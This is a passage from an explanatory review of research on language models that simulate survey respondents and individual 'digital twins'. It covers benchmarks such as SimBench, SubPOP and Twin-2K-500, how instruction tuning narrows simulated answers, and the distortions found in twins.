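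*Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) compares all three situations on OpinionQA. Its alternative to language models is a network that links each person to their demographic groups and chosen answers. The method represents each person, group and answer as a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list from those of its neighbours, then predicts new links. It uses text only for new questions, where it converts a language model's internal representation of each answer into such a list. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that each method predicted correctly.

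| Method | Missing answers | New people | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Best prompted small model | 48.0 | 39.5 | 46.2 |
| Decision trees using demographics | 50.2 | 50.2 | – |
| Matrix factorisation | 52.1 | – | – |
| Best fine-tuned language model | 56.8 | 50.5 | 51.8 |
| Graph network | 57.0 | 50.7 | 50.1 |

Once some people have answered a question, a language model has almost no advantage over simpler models in predicting how other people will answer it. The best fine-tuned model beat decision trees by 0.3 points on this task, and the graph network did as well as the fine-tuned model with about a thousandth of the parameters. Language models are worth their extra size on new questions, where predicting answers requires interpreting the wording.

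Even the strongest models of late 2026 predict survey answers better when given real answers to related questions. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose average answers would be equally accurate. On recent American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth about 30 respondents when given no survey results. Adding results from other pollsters' surveys of the same week raised this only to 31, but adding results for half of the same survey's questions raised it to 54. The largest gains came when the prompt included a closely related item, such as another politician's approval rating. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, also use results from the same survey, without training a model. They weight a set of prompted personas to reproduce the survey's known results, then use those weights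 to predict answers to its other questions.

### Survey habits or knowledge of the group?

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the question of whether tuning on survey results produces a more general model of human behaviour or "a more specialized mimic". Part of SubPOP's improvement probably comes from patterns that hold for every group, such as how rarely everyone picks the same option. Two results suggest this. A quarter of the data produced most of the gain, and all 22 groups gained by similar amounts, between 38 and 54 percent. Suh and colleagues present the even gains as a sign of balance, but a model could also produce them by learning only how Americans in general answer polls.

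The researchers tested whether the trained model uses the group label. They prompted it as one group and measured how far its answers were from each group's real answers. If the label matters, the distance should be smallest when the two groups match and should grow as they become less alike. The trained Llama-2-7B showed this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data covered only two. The untrained model did not, so the trained model had learned something about groups. How much of the gain from training depends on this is unknown, because the researchers report neither the average score with a wrong label, as Cao and colleagues did for countries, nor the score from predicting the national average for every group.

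Bang and colleagues come closer to separating the two kinds of knowledge, using models that were not fine-tuned on survey answers. For an American subgroup, the national result alone predicted the group's answers as well as a survey of 15 of its members would, and the strongest model alone did as well as a survey of 27. When the prompt included the national result, the model did as well as a survey of 163. The model could evidently predict a good deal about how groups differ from the country as a whole, and its main weakness was in predicting the national result.

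Huang, Li and Shao (*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, 2025) argue that SubPOP-style training mostly reproduces its training data. They collected small samples of answers to a question, trained models on them and tried to predict the full survey's results for the same question. The samples themselves were 0.135 from the full results on average, and the trained models were between 0.119 and 0.139 away, so using the samples directly would have worked nearly as well. Their own method reduced the distance to between 0.103 and 0.113 by adding a second stage that pools evidence from many groups to learn how answers shift when one trait changes. The objection is weaker for new questions, where there is no sample to copy. On those questions, SubPOP-style training cut Qwen3-32B's distance from 0.088 to 0.062, and the two-stage method reached 0.051.

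### SocSci210: from opinion polls to experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the same approach to survey experiments, in which researchers show people different texts and compare their answers. They assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 American experiments. They trained models on individual answers from 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

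Training lowered Qwen2.5-14B's Wasserstein distance from 0.205 to 0.151. Predicting equal shares for every answer gave 0.203 and resampling the human answers gave 0.125, so the trained model closed about 67 percent of the gap between them. GPT-4o closed 37 percent with a basic prompt and 54 percent with five example answers. These percentages may be too high, because with an average of nearly 500 answers per combination of text and question, resampling should give a distance of roughly 0.02, not 0.125. Either many combinations had far fewer answers or the 0.125 figure is too high, and a lower figure would reduce all three percentages.

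While the distributions improved, the score for individual answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. This is the trade-off described in the first section, where reproducing a group's 60–40 split meant predicting fewer individuals correctly. Another training method that contrasts people who gave different answers to the same question raised the individual score to 74.0 percent but left the distance at 0.181.

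New questions were again harder than new variations on old ones. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on some of the texts in an experiment and tested it on the others with the same questions, the distance was 0.077. It was 0.125 for new questions from an experiment the model had trained on, and 0.153 for new experiments. Results also vary by task in psychology. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 160 experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that Centaur accounts for over 90 percent of the variation in people's behaviour on some tasks and under 10 percent on others.

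## SimBench: twenty datasets on one scale

Centaur's uneven record is a reason not to judge a model by one kind of task. Most earlier studies used only one kind, and each had its own questions, prompts and distance measure, so their results were hard to compare. In October 2025 Hu and colleagues released SimBench, which puts 20 datasets into one format and scores every model on the same scale. Much of it is opinion polls, but it also includes gambles, moral dilemmas and jokes that people rated for funniness.

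### What went into it

Hu and colleagues searched social science archives and the data behind well-known papers for datasets with many participants, a licence that allows redistribution, and self-contained multiple-choice questions in English or a validated translation. These rules excluded the General Social Survey because of its licence, and the psychology replication project Many Labs because of its complicated experimental conditions.

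The table sorts the 7,167 cases in SimBenchPop, the part of the benchmark that tests predictions for everyone who took part in a dataset.

| Type | Datasets | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, European Social Survey, International Social Survey Programme, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, TISP (trust in science), ConspiracyCorr (conspiracy theories) | 3,530 |
| Personality and attitude tests | Big Five, Machiavellianism, right-wing authoritarianism | 372 |
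| Choices between gambles | Choices13k | 500 |
| Moral dilemmas | Moral Machine and Moral Machine Classic | 515 |
| Judgments | ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), DICES (is a chatbot's reply safe?), NumberGame (does a number fit a pattern?), Jester (is a joke funny?) | 1,636 |
| Knowledge questions | WisdomOfCrowds, a general knowledge test | 614 |

Most questions needed little change. The researchers gave each answer option a letter and divided Jester's scale, which ran from −10 to 10, into five bands. They took at most 500 cases from each dataset. On the knowledge questions, the target is the distribution of people's answers, including mistakes, so a model that puts all its probability on the correct answer can score badly.

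The other part, SimBenchGrouped, has 6,343 subgroup cases from OpinionQA, the European Social Survey, the International Social Survey Programme, Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. Each group has at least 300 respondents, and the researchers favoured questions on which groups differ most. These are all survey questions, which brings opinion surveys to about 73 percent of the cases across both parts, so the overall SimBench score mainly reflects how well models predict survey answers.

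The whole-population prompts vary in how much they reveal about the respondents. The Choices13k prompt describes American crowdworkers. The default description for Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey gives only the year, and GlobalOpinionQA has no description. A model therefore has to predict the pooled answers of people in 39 African countries without being told that they live in Africa, unless the question reveals this. The best models still did well on Afrobarometer, which suggests that they rely heavily on how people in general answer such questions.

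### A score that starts at equal shares

For a single question, the SimBench score is

score = 100 × [1 − TV(people, model) ÷ TV(people, equal shares)],

where TV is total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and equal shares score 0. In the gun example from the first section, the overconfident model was 0.35 from the (invented) human answers and equal shares were 0.15 away, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.35/0.15), or −133.

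This version works badly when people are evenly or almost evenly divided. If they split 51 to 49, a model that predicts 55 to 45 scores −300 despite being only four points off. If they split exactly in half, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide the model's distance on each question by the average distance of equal shares over the whole dataset, which is 0.335 for SimBenchPop. The 55–45 prediction then scores 88, and the overconfident model in the gun example scores −4. Equal shares still average zero over a dataset, but they score 55 on the gun question and below zero on questions where people largely agree.

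On some datasets even a perfect model could not score 100, because each question has too few human answers. NumberGame has about ten per question. If people in general would split 80 to 20, a sample of ten would miss that split by almost ten percentage points on average. On a dataset made up of such questions, a model that predicted the true split would score about 68. Choices13k, with 17 answers per question, has the same problem to a lesser degree. The score does not correct for this sampling error.

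### What 45 models scored

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1, the best open model, with 34.52. Of the 45 entries, 34 scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, all of them models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

The score doesn't support Hu and colleagues' claim that the best model's predictions are still closer to equal shares than to people's answers. If 70 percent of people say yes and a model predicts 82 percent, the question-level score is 40, yet the prediction is much closer to people's answers than to equal shares.

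Larger models generally did better, as the table shows. The base scores come from token probabilities and the tuned scores from verbalised distributions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
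| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |

The researchers describe the gain as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in model size adds about the same number of points. The tuned Llama models fit this well, gaining roughly 16 to 18 points per tenfold increase up to 405 billion parameters. Tuned Qwen fits less well, gaining 14 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters but only 7 more by 72 billion. Base models gained less from size. OLMo-2 rose 13 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen rose less than 5 between 3 and 72 billion, and Llama fell slightly.

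Longer reasoning didn't consistently help. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4,000 tokens to think lowered its score to 39.46. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points, while o4-mini gained 1.2 points at high reasoning effort compared with low. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes a model too rational to predict people who answer by rule of thumb.

General knowledge seems to matter more. For eight of the models, the researchers compared SimBench scores with results on five well-known benchmarks. The correlation was 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and only 0.479 with a set of competition mathematics problems. With only eight models, these figures are imprecise. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics, so the ranking of the benchmarks could easily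 change. The link with knowledge could also arise because a model that has absorbed more facts has probably absorbed more published survey results. The researchers reply that the best scores on OpinionQA, whose data are the most likely to be in training text, are only about 60. Scores that low rule out wholesale memorisation, but the models may still recall some of the results.

Results varied widely by task. The best models did well on opinion surveys and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On Machiavellianism, conspiracy theories and jokes, they often did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues think safety training discourages models from voicing objectionable views. This may explain the results on Machiavellianism and conspiracy theories, but finding a joke funny isn't objectionable, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on the test of right-wing authoritarianism,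 which also involves objectionable views.

SimBench compares each model's score for a subgroup with its score for the general population on the same question. Averaged over all kinds of groups, the five best models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower for subgroups. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups and 4.8 for religious denominations, but 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender. Because SimBench uses questions chosen to divide groups, the drop would probably be smaller on an ordinary questionnaire.

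### Scores since 2025

The newest models on SimBench's published list date from spring 2025, so progress since then has to be judged from other tests. OpinionQA allows a rough comparison. Grief-Albert and colleagues' result with Claude Opus 4.6 on the economic inequality poll comes to about 54 when its distance is divided by that of equal shares, as in SimBench. That is no better than the roughly 60 that the best 2025 models reached on SimBench's OpinionQA questions. The two figures use different distance measures and questions, so they don't rule out progress, but they show no sign of a large jump.

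In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared three general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Chiron, which they had trained on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, the general models predicted 39 to 42 percent of individual answers correctly, and Chiron predicted 50 percent.

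The gap was much wider for experiments. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of each treatment by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two conditions' average answers divided by the spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The general models' estimates were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average and Chiron's by 0.22. A model whose simulated people are too much alike will exaggerate *d*, because halving the spread doubles *d*. The test appears to build each distribution from many separate answers, so it doesn't show how well these models would do if asked for percentages, as in SimBench. But the results suggest that simulated people were still too uniform in late 2026.

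### The price of instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues trace this uniformity to instruction tuning. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, using the normalised entropy from the census test. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that level, tuning lowered the score.

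SimBench explains this with the two forms of KL divergence described for SubPOP. Pretraining minimizes forward KL, so a base model learns to give some probability to everything people write. Training on human ratings is closer to minimizing reverse KL, which lets a model settle on one well-rated answer and ignore the others.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing equal shares for every answer would also produce it. For example, if a tuned model predicts an 80–20 split on a question where people split 95–5, and a 60–40 split on one where they split 52–48, equal shares would be 30 percentage points less accurate than the model on the first question and 6 points more accurate on the second. The tuned model has not suppressed the minority on the first question, since it predicts more disagreement than there is. Many of the base models scored close to zero, and the census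 study found that base models' answers were nearly flat, so some of their advantage on divisive questions may come from guessing nearly equal shares.

Studies that follow one model through its training give stronger evidence about the effects of tuning. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compared the spread of simulated answers to the World Values Survey with the spread of people's real answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B produced 1.22 times the human spread. The first stage of tuning it into the chat model Tulu 3 cut that ratio by 0.63 and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training the tuned model on the survey itself brought accuracy to 57.9 percent, the highest of any model tested, but its answers had only half the human spread.

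Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that tuned models did worse than their base versions in every model family they could compare, and that the gap widened with each stage of tuning. Further training on ordinary text did not have this effect. Asking a tuned model to describe the distribution produced less than half the error of averaging its answers under many personas. Tuning therefore seems to impair how a model answers as a respondent much more than what it can report about respondents.

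That distinction helps explain the seemingly opposite results from SimBench and Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from psychology experiments. Tuned models take all the top places on SimBench. But when Marcel Binz and colleagues tested models on Psych-201, base models predicted participants' answers better than their tuned versions in nearly every comparison, and models trained to reason did worst, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. The gap also grew with each generation of Qwen. Binz's team scored the probability that a model gave to each person's actual response, whereas SimBench lets a tuned model state percentages.

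The Decoder reports that tuned models also did worse when the researchers counted only correct answers, a measure that ignores how confident a model is, so overconfidence probably isn't the whole problem. Adding participants' real age, nationality, education and other details to the prompt made practically no difference.

### Separating the two effects

If tuning narrows a model's answers, one may wonder why tuned models still lead on SimBench. Hu and colleagues argue that it has a second, larger effect in the other direction, and they estimate both with a mediation analysis. This fits two equations:

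entropy of prediction = *a* × tuned + controls

score = *c* × tuned + *b* × entropy of prediction + controls

Here "tuned" is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The controls are the entropy of people's answers, the dataset and the model family. The effect through entropy is *a* × *b*, and *c* is the remaining effect.

Tuning lowered the entropy of predictions by 0.11. Each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so this drop lowered the score by about 1.7 points. The remaining effect, *c*, was a gain of 6.5 points, for a net gain of 4.7. The researchers attributed the 6.5-point gain to a better grasp of instructions and personas.

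That last step is a guess, because the analysis can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the method of reading the answers. It used token probabilities for every base model and stated percentages for every tuned model, so *c* includes the benefit of asking for percentages. The comparison of reading methods in the census section suggests that this benefit is large. The equations also assume that extra entropy has the same effect on every question, although the trade-off implies that it helps where people disagree and hurts where they agree.

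A comparison with Centaur and the smaller Minitaur, two models trained on psychology experiments, gives some independent support. Both start from Llama 3.1, and the researchers read their predictions from token probabilities, as they did for the base versions.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.12 | 1.21 |
| Instruction-tuned | −0.15 | 16.56 |
| Trained on psychology experiments | 14.50 | 8.54 |

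The psychology-trained models improved most on questions that divide people, and the generally tuned models did best on questions where people agree. Hu and colleagues conclude that a better simulator would combine the two kinds of training. General tuning helped the large model more than psychology training did, but only psychology training helped the small model.

### A stricter test on two surveys

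SimBench compares models with a baseline that gives each answer option an equal share, which is easy to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026) uses a much harder baseline. It tests models on ten General Social Survey questions from 2016 to 2024 and 16 World Values Survey questions from 63 countries. Each persona listed one real respondent's demographic traits. The model gave either a single answer or a probability for each option.

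Their main baseline is a lookup table. They split the respondents in half, and for each person in one half, the table returns the most common answer among similar people in the other half. Similar people have the same education, race, sex and political views in the American survey, and the same country, education and age group in the international survey. If fewer than 20 people match, the lookup uses a broader group. The next table shows the percentage of individual answers that each predictor got exactly right.

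| Predictor | General Social Survey, single answer | General Social Survey, probabilities | World Values Survey, single answer | World Values Survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 50.9 | 17.9 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

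No model beat the table, and logistic regression on the same traits reached 62.2 percent on the American questions. The missing figure is for a model that returned unusable output 85 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 40 percent of the World Values Survey prompts that asked for probabilities, so its figure of 26.9 covers only the other 60 percent.

The international result looks worse than it is because most of those questions use a ten-point scale, on which a near miss counts as a complete failure. Measured in scale points, Sonnet's single answers were off by 1.84 on average and the table's by 1.74. The table also needs thousands of real answers to the question it predicts, so its success, like that of the decision trees in the SubPOP section, is weak evidence of how it would do on new questions.

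When they pooled the predictions, the models came much closer to the human distribution, particularly when asked for probabilities. In that respect the study agrees with SimBench. It also offers a possible reason for SimBench's losses on political and religious groups, which is that models exaggerate how far groups differ. The measure is

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation in answers,

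which is 0 if group membership reveals nothing about a person's answer and 1 if it determines the answer. Political views account for about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67 percent in the models' answers. This is an extreme case. Sonnet's median excess on the American questions was 0.08 with single answers and 0.10 with probabilities.

Some exaggeration of group differences is unavoidable when a model gives a single answer for each person. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, equally large, say yes. The true η² is 0.04. A model that gives each person the most likely answer for their group answers yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, so its η² is 1. The lookup table would exaggerate in the same way, so no predictor that gives single answers can do its best on both of the study's main measures.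 The result for probabilities is more troubling, because the model could have used them to express the disagreement within each group.

The exaggeration matters to anyone who uses simulated people to choose an audience. Sonnet's single answers gave the wrong group as most inclined to a given view in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. Real education groups differed by less than five points on whether the government or individuals should provide for people, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

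Chen and colleagues conclude that a more capable model is not a safer one. This seems to conflict with SimBench's finding that larger models score better, but their figures partly agree with it. The larger Llama predicted individuals better than the smaller one on both surveys, and whole populations too when asked for probabilities. When asked for single answers, it matched whole populations less well and exaggerated group differences more, with a median excess in η² of 0.136 on the World Values Survey, against 0.030 for the smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also giving single answers, matched whole populations better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys, but its median excess was higher on both. A model can therefore score better on the whole population while exaggerating the differences between groups more.

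## Twin-2K-500: predicting one person's answers

Chen and colleagues tested personas that listed only a few demographic traits, and a simple table of similar people's answers predicted individuals at least as well as those personas did. Researchers who build digital twins hope to do better by giving the model hours of material about one person.

### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues collected this material for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) by having an AI voice interviewer speak with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed the script of an existing research project, with requests such as "Tell me the story of your life", and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games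 for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

To create a twin, the researchers put the transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They left out survey questions that overlapped heavily with the interview. The researchers judged the twins against this retest:

retest-normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the twin matches ÷ share that the person matches two weeks later.

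In 2024 this figure was 85 percent. A later version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of persona on 150 survey questions. The last column of the table puts each predictor's score on a scale where 0 percent is the score for giving everyone the sample's most common answer and 100 percent is the retest score.

| Predictor | Exact matches | Divided by retest | Share of the gap closed |
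|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

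Dividing by the retest makes every predictor look good. A "twin" that always gives the most common answer to each question already gets 75 percent. The interviews still do well in the last column, which is more informative. They closed half of the gap, while demographics closed almost none of it.

In the interviews, people state the answers to about one in ten survey questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, if someone mentions studying full time, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Twins built from bullet-point summaries of the interviews matched 68.7 percent of answers, so what people said mattered more than how they said it. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, the twins still matched 67.1 percent.

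Decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the target question, using demographics and other survey answers as inputs, reached 72.6 percent. The best twins did as well without such training. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached 75.2 percent when fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers, but only 62.2 percent when fine-tuned with demographics alone.

The twins did much worse on the economic games, which included deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices were off by 0.29 on average when the model had the two-hour interview and survey answers, and by 0.27 when it had only demographics, so the extra information did not help. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices changed by 0.21 on the retest.

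### A public set of twins

The interviews from the 2024 study are not public, so other researchers could not check or improve on the result. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore built *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that anyone can use. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and surveyed them in four waves in early 2025. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, 2,058 finished all four, which took almost two and a half hours in total.

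Of the 500 questions in the first three waves, 279 tested personality, 85 tested knowledge and reasoning, 34 measured economic preferences and 14 asked about demographics. The other 88 came from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment and from a pricing study that asked whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. Toubia and colleagues held back the answers to these 88 questions to test the twins. They repeated the questions in the fourth wave to measure how consistently people answer.

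Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, much as Taday Morocho and colleagues did. They define accuracy as one minus the ratio of the error to the range of the scale. People scored 81.7 percent against their own earlier answers, and the twins, run on GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.7 percent. The twins' score was about 88 percent of the people's, close to the ratio in the interview study. But random answers scored 59.2 percent, or 72 percent of the retest score, so the twins closed a little over half of the gap between guessing and human consistency. Accuracy stayed between 67.9 and 71.9 percent when the model, prompt or answer format changed.

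Toubia and colleagues also checked whether the twins showed the same biases as people. In experiments that gave people different versions of a question, the participants showed ten known effects and the twins showed six of them. Some failures came from the model's factual knowledge. An anchor is an arbitrary number that sways people's estimates, but it had no effect on the twins' estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, because 98.8 percent of them gave the correct figure, 54. Other failures seem to reflect a difference in attitude. About 45 percent of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk, compared with only 4 percent of the twins.

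These first tests did not include a persona with demographics alone, so nobody could tell whether the hundreds of other answers had helped.

### The mega-study

The answer also matters commercially, since investors have put $100 million into Simile, a startup based on the interview study. Several of the dataset's makers joined a larger group, mostly at Columbia University, to investigate. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the group invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The topics included hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation, luxury goods, privacy and creativity. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered the 164 outcomes they would measure, such as how likely a person was to share a particular article.

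For each person, GPT-4.1 received the full record from the earlier waves, about 128,000 characters, and then the same new questions. The researchers repeated the test with only the 14 demographic answers and with no persona. The table gives averages over the outcomes. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
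|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding several hundred answers to the demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. Correlation improved more clearly but stayed low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between people's height and intelligence. Some of this correlation may not come from the persona. It was already 0.080 without one, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the version.

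The twins' average answers were not reliable either. They differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, about the error expected from averaging the answers of eight randomly chosen people. (Peng and colleagues round this to ten.) For comparison, Bang and colleagues' strongest model was about as accurate on American polls as a sample of 30 respondents.

The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, but none did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output turned off. That setup reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary one-tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Correlations were higher for outcomes about reasoning and technology, and lower for politics and for questions on which people feel pressure to give a respectable answer.

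### High accuracy without telling people apart

Accuracy can be high even when a twin has learned nothing about the person. Suppose five people answer 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares three ways of predicting their answers.

| Predictions | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.4 | 0.93 | none |
| 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
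| Random answers from 1 to 7 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0 |

Always predicting 5 is wrong by one point for two people and right for three. The average error is 0.4 points on a scale with a range of 6, so accuracy is 1 − 0.4/6, or 0.93. But these predictions don't distinguish between the five people. Correlation can't be calculated when every prediction is the same, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. The second set of predictions separates the two kinds of people perfectly but is two points too low for everyone, so its accuracy is below that of random guessing.

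The same split appears in real outcomes, but it is milder. On a question about feeling a lack of control, using the full record instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The right score depends on the use, since a company needs correlation to identify the customers most likely to buy a product but accurate averages to estimate how many will buy it.

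### Correlation across questions and across people

The 2024 interview study reported much higher correlations than the mega-study, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two teams calculated them differently. The mega-study calculated a correlation across people for each question, while the interview study calculated one across questions for each person. The interview study's method tests whether a twin gives high answers to the same questions as its person. This correlation can be high even if all the twins are identical, as in this invented example with answers from 1 to 7.

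| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Every twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My family matters to me | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| I enjoy public speaking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| I like trying new food | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I often lose my temper | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across the four statements, the twins' answers correlate at 0.97 with Ana's, 0.94 with Ben's and 0.97 with Cleo's. These correlations are high only because most people value their families more than public speaking. On any single statement, the twins' answers don't correlate with those of the three people, because the twins all give the same answer.

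Something like this probably happened with personality in the newer interview study. Predictions from demographics alone had an average error of 0.65 points, the same as predicting the sample's average score for everyone, even though they had a correlation of 0.73 with people's five trait scores.

The choice of score doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though. Park and colleagues also counted exact matches, and by that measure predictions from interviews beat both predictions from demographics and guessing the most common answer by about nine or ten points. They also report a correlation of 0.64 between twins and people on the General Social Survey's ordered questions. This is a polychoric correlation, which estimates the link between underlying attitudes and tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. If it was calculated across people, as such correlations normally are, it is still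 far above the mega-study's 0.197.

The more likely explanation is how closely the person's record relates to the new question. Someone's life story and views on abortion reveal a good deal about their religion and politics, which fill much of the General Social Survey. A personality test reveals less about how that person would react to a hiring algorithm. Peng and colleagues tested this by training XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on other participants' real answers to the new questions. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with the full record and 650 people to learn from. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, without having seen any of those answers, so most of the shortfall must come from what the record contains. This explanation also fits the economic games, where the interviews did not improve predictions either.

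The optimistic and pessimistic studies are compatible. A detailed record of a person helps a model predict attitudes close to those the person has already described, but it adds little when the question is about a new situation.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the twins' errors. These findings are exploratory because the researchers did not register hypotheses about the patterns in advance.

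One is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by 0.175 from the model's answers without a persona and by 0.252 from the answers of the people they imitated.

The limited individuality of the twins came largely from demographics. The full twins' answers differed by only 0.132 from those of twins built on demographics alone, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence of stereotyping. Comparing the twins with people exaggerates the problem somewhat, because human answers also vary by chance. In the Twin-2K-500 retest, people's answers differed by 0.18 from their earlier ones.

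The third distortion, representation bias, is uneven accuracy across groups. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Moderates may be easier to predict partly because this accuracy score favours answers near the middle of a scale.

The twins were also more likely than their human counterparts to think that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's health care. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion. Peng and colleagues call these views "pro-human" and "pro-technology" and count them as ideological bias. The original dataset had a similar gap, with about 45 percent of people supporting more deportations and 74 percent of the twins opposing them.

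The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins answered factual questions perfectly and avoided common errors of judgment. Adding a third product to a choice between two can change which one people prefer, but it did not change the twins' preferences in the same way. The twins strongly preferred a preselected option in a famous published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect, probably because the published result was in the model's training data.

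In the new version of their study, Park and colleagues checked whether interviews and survey answers reduce such problems. The table shows some of their measures.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
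| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
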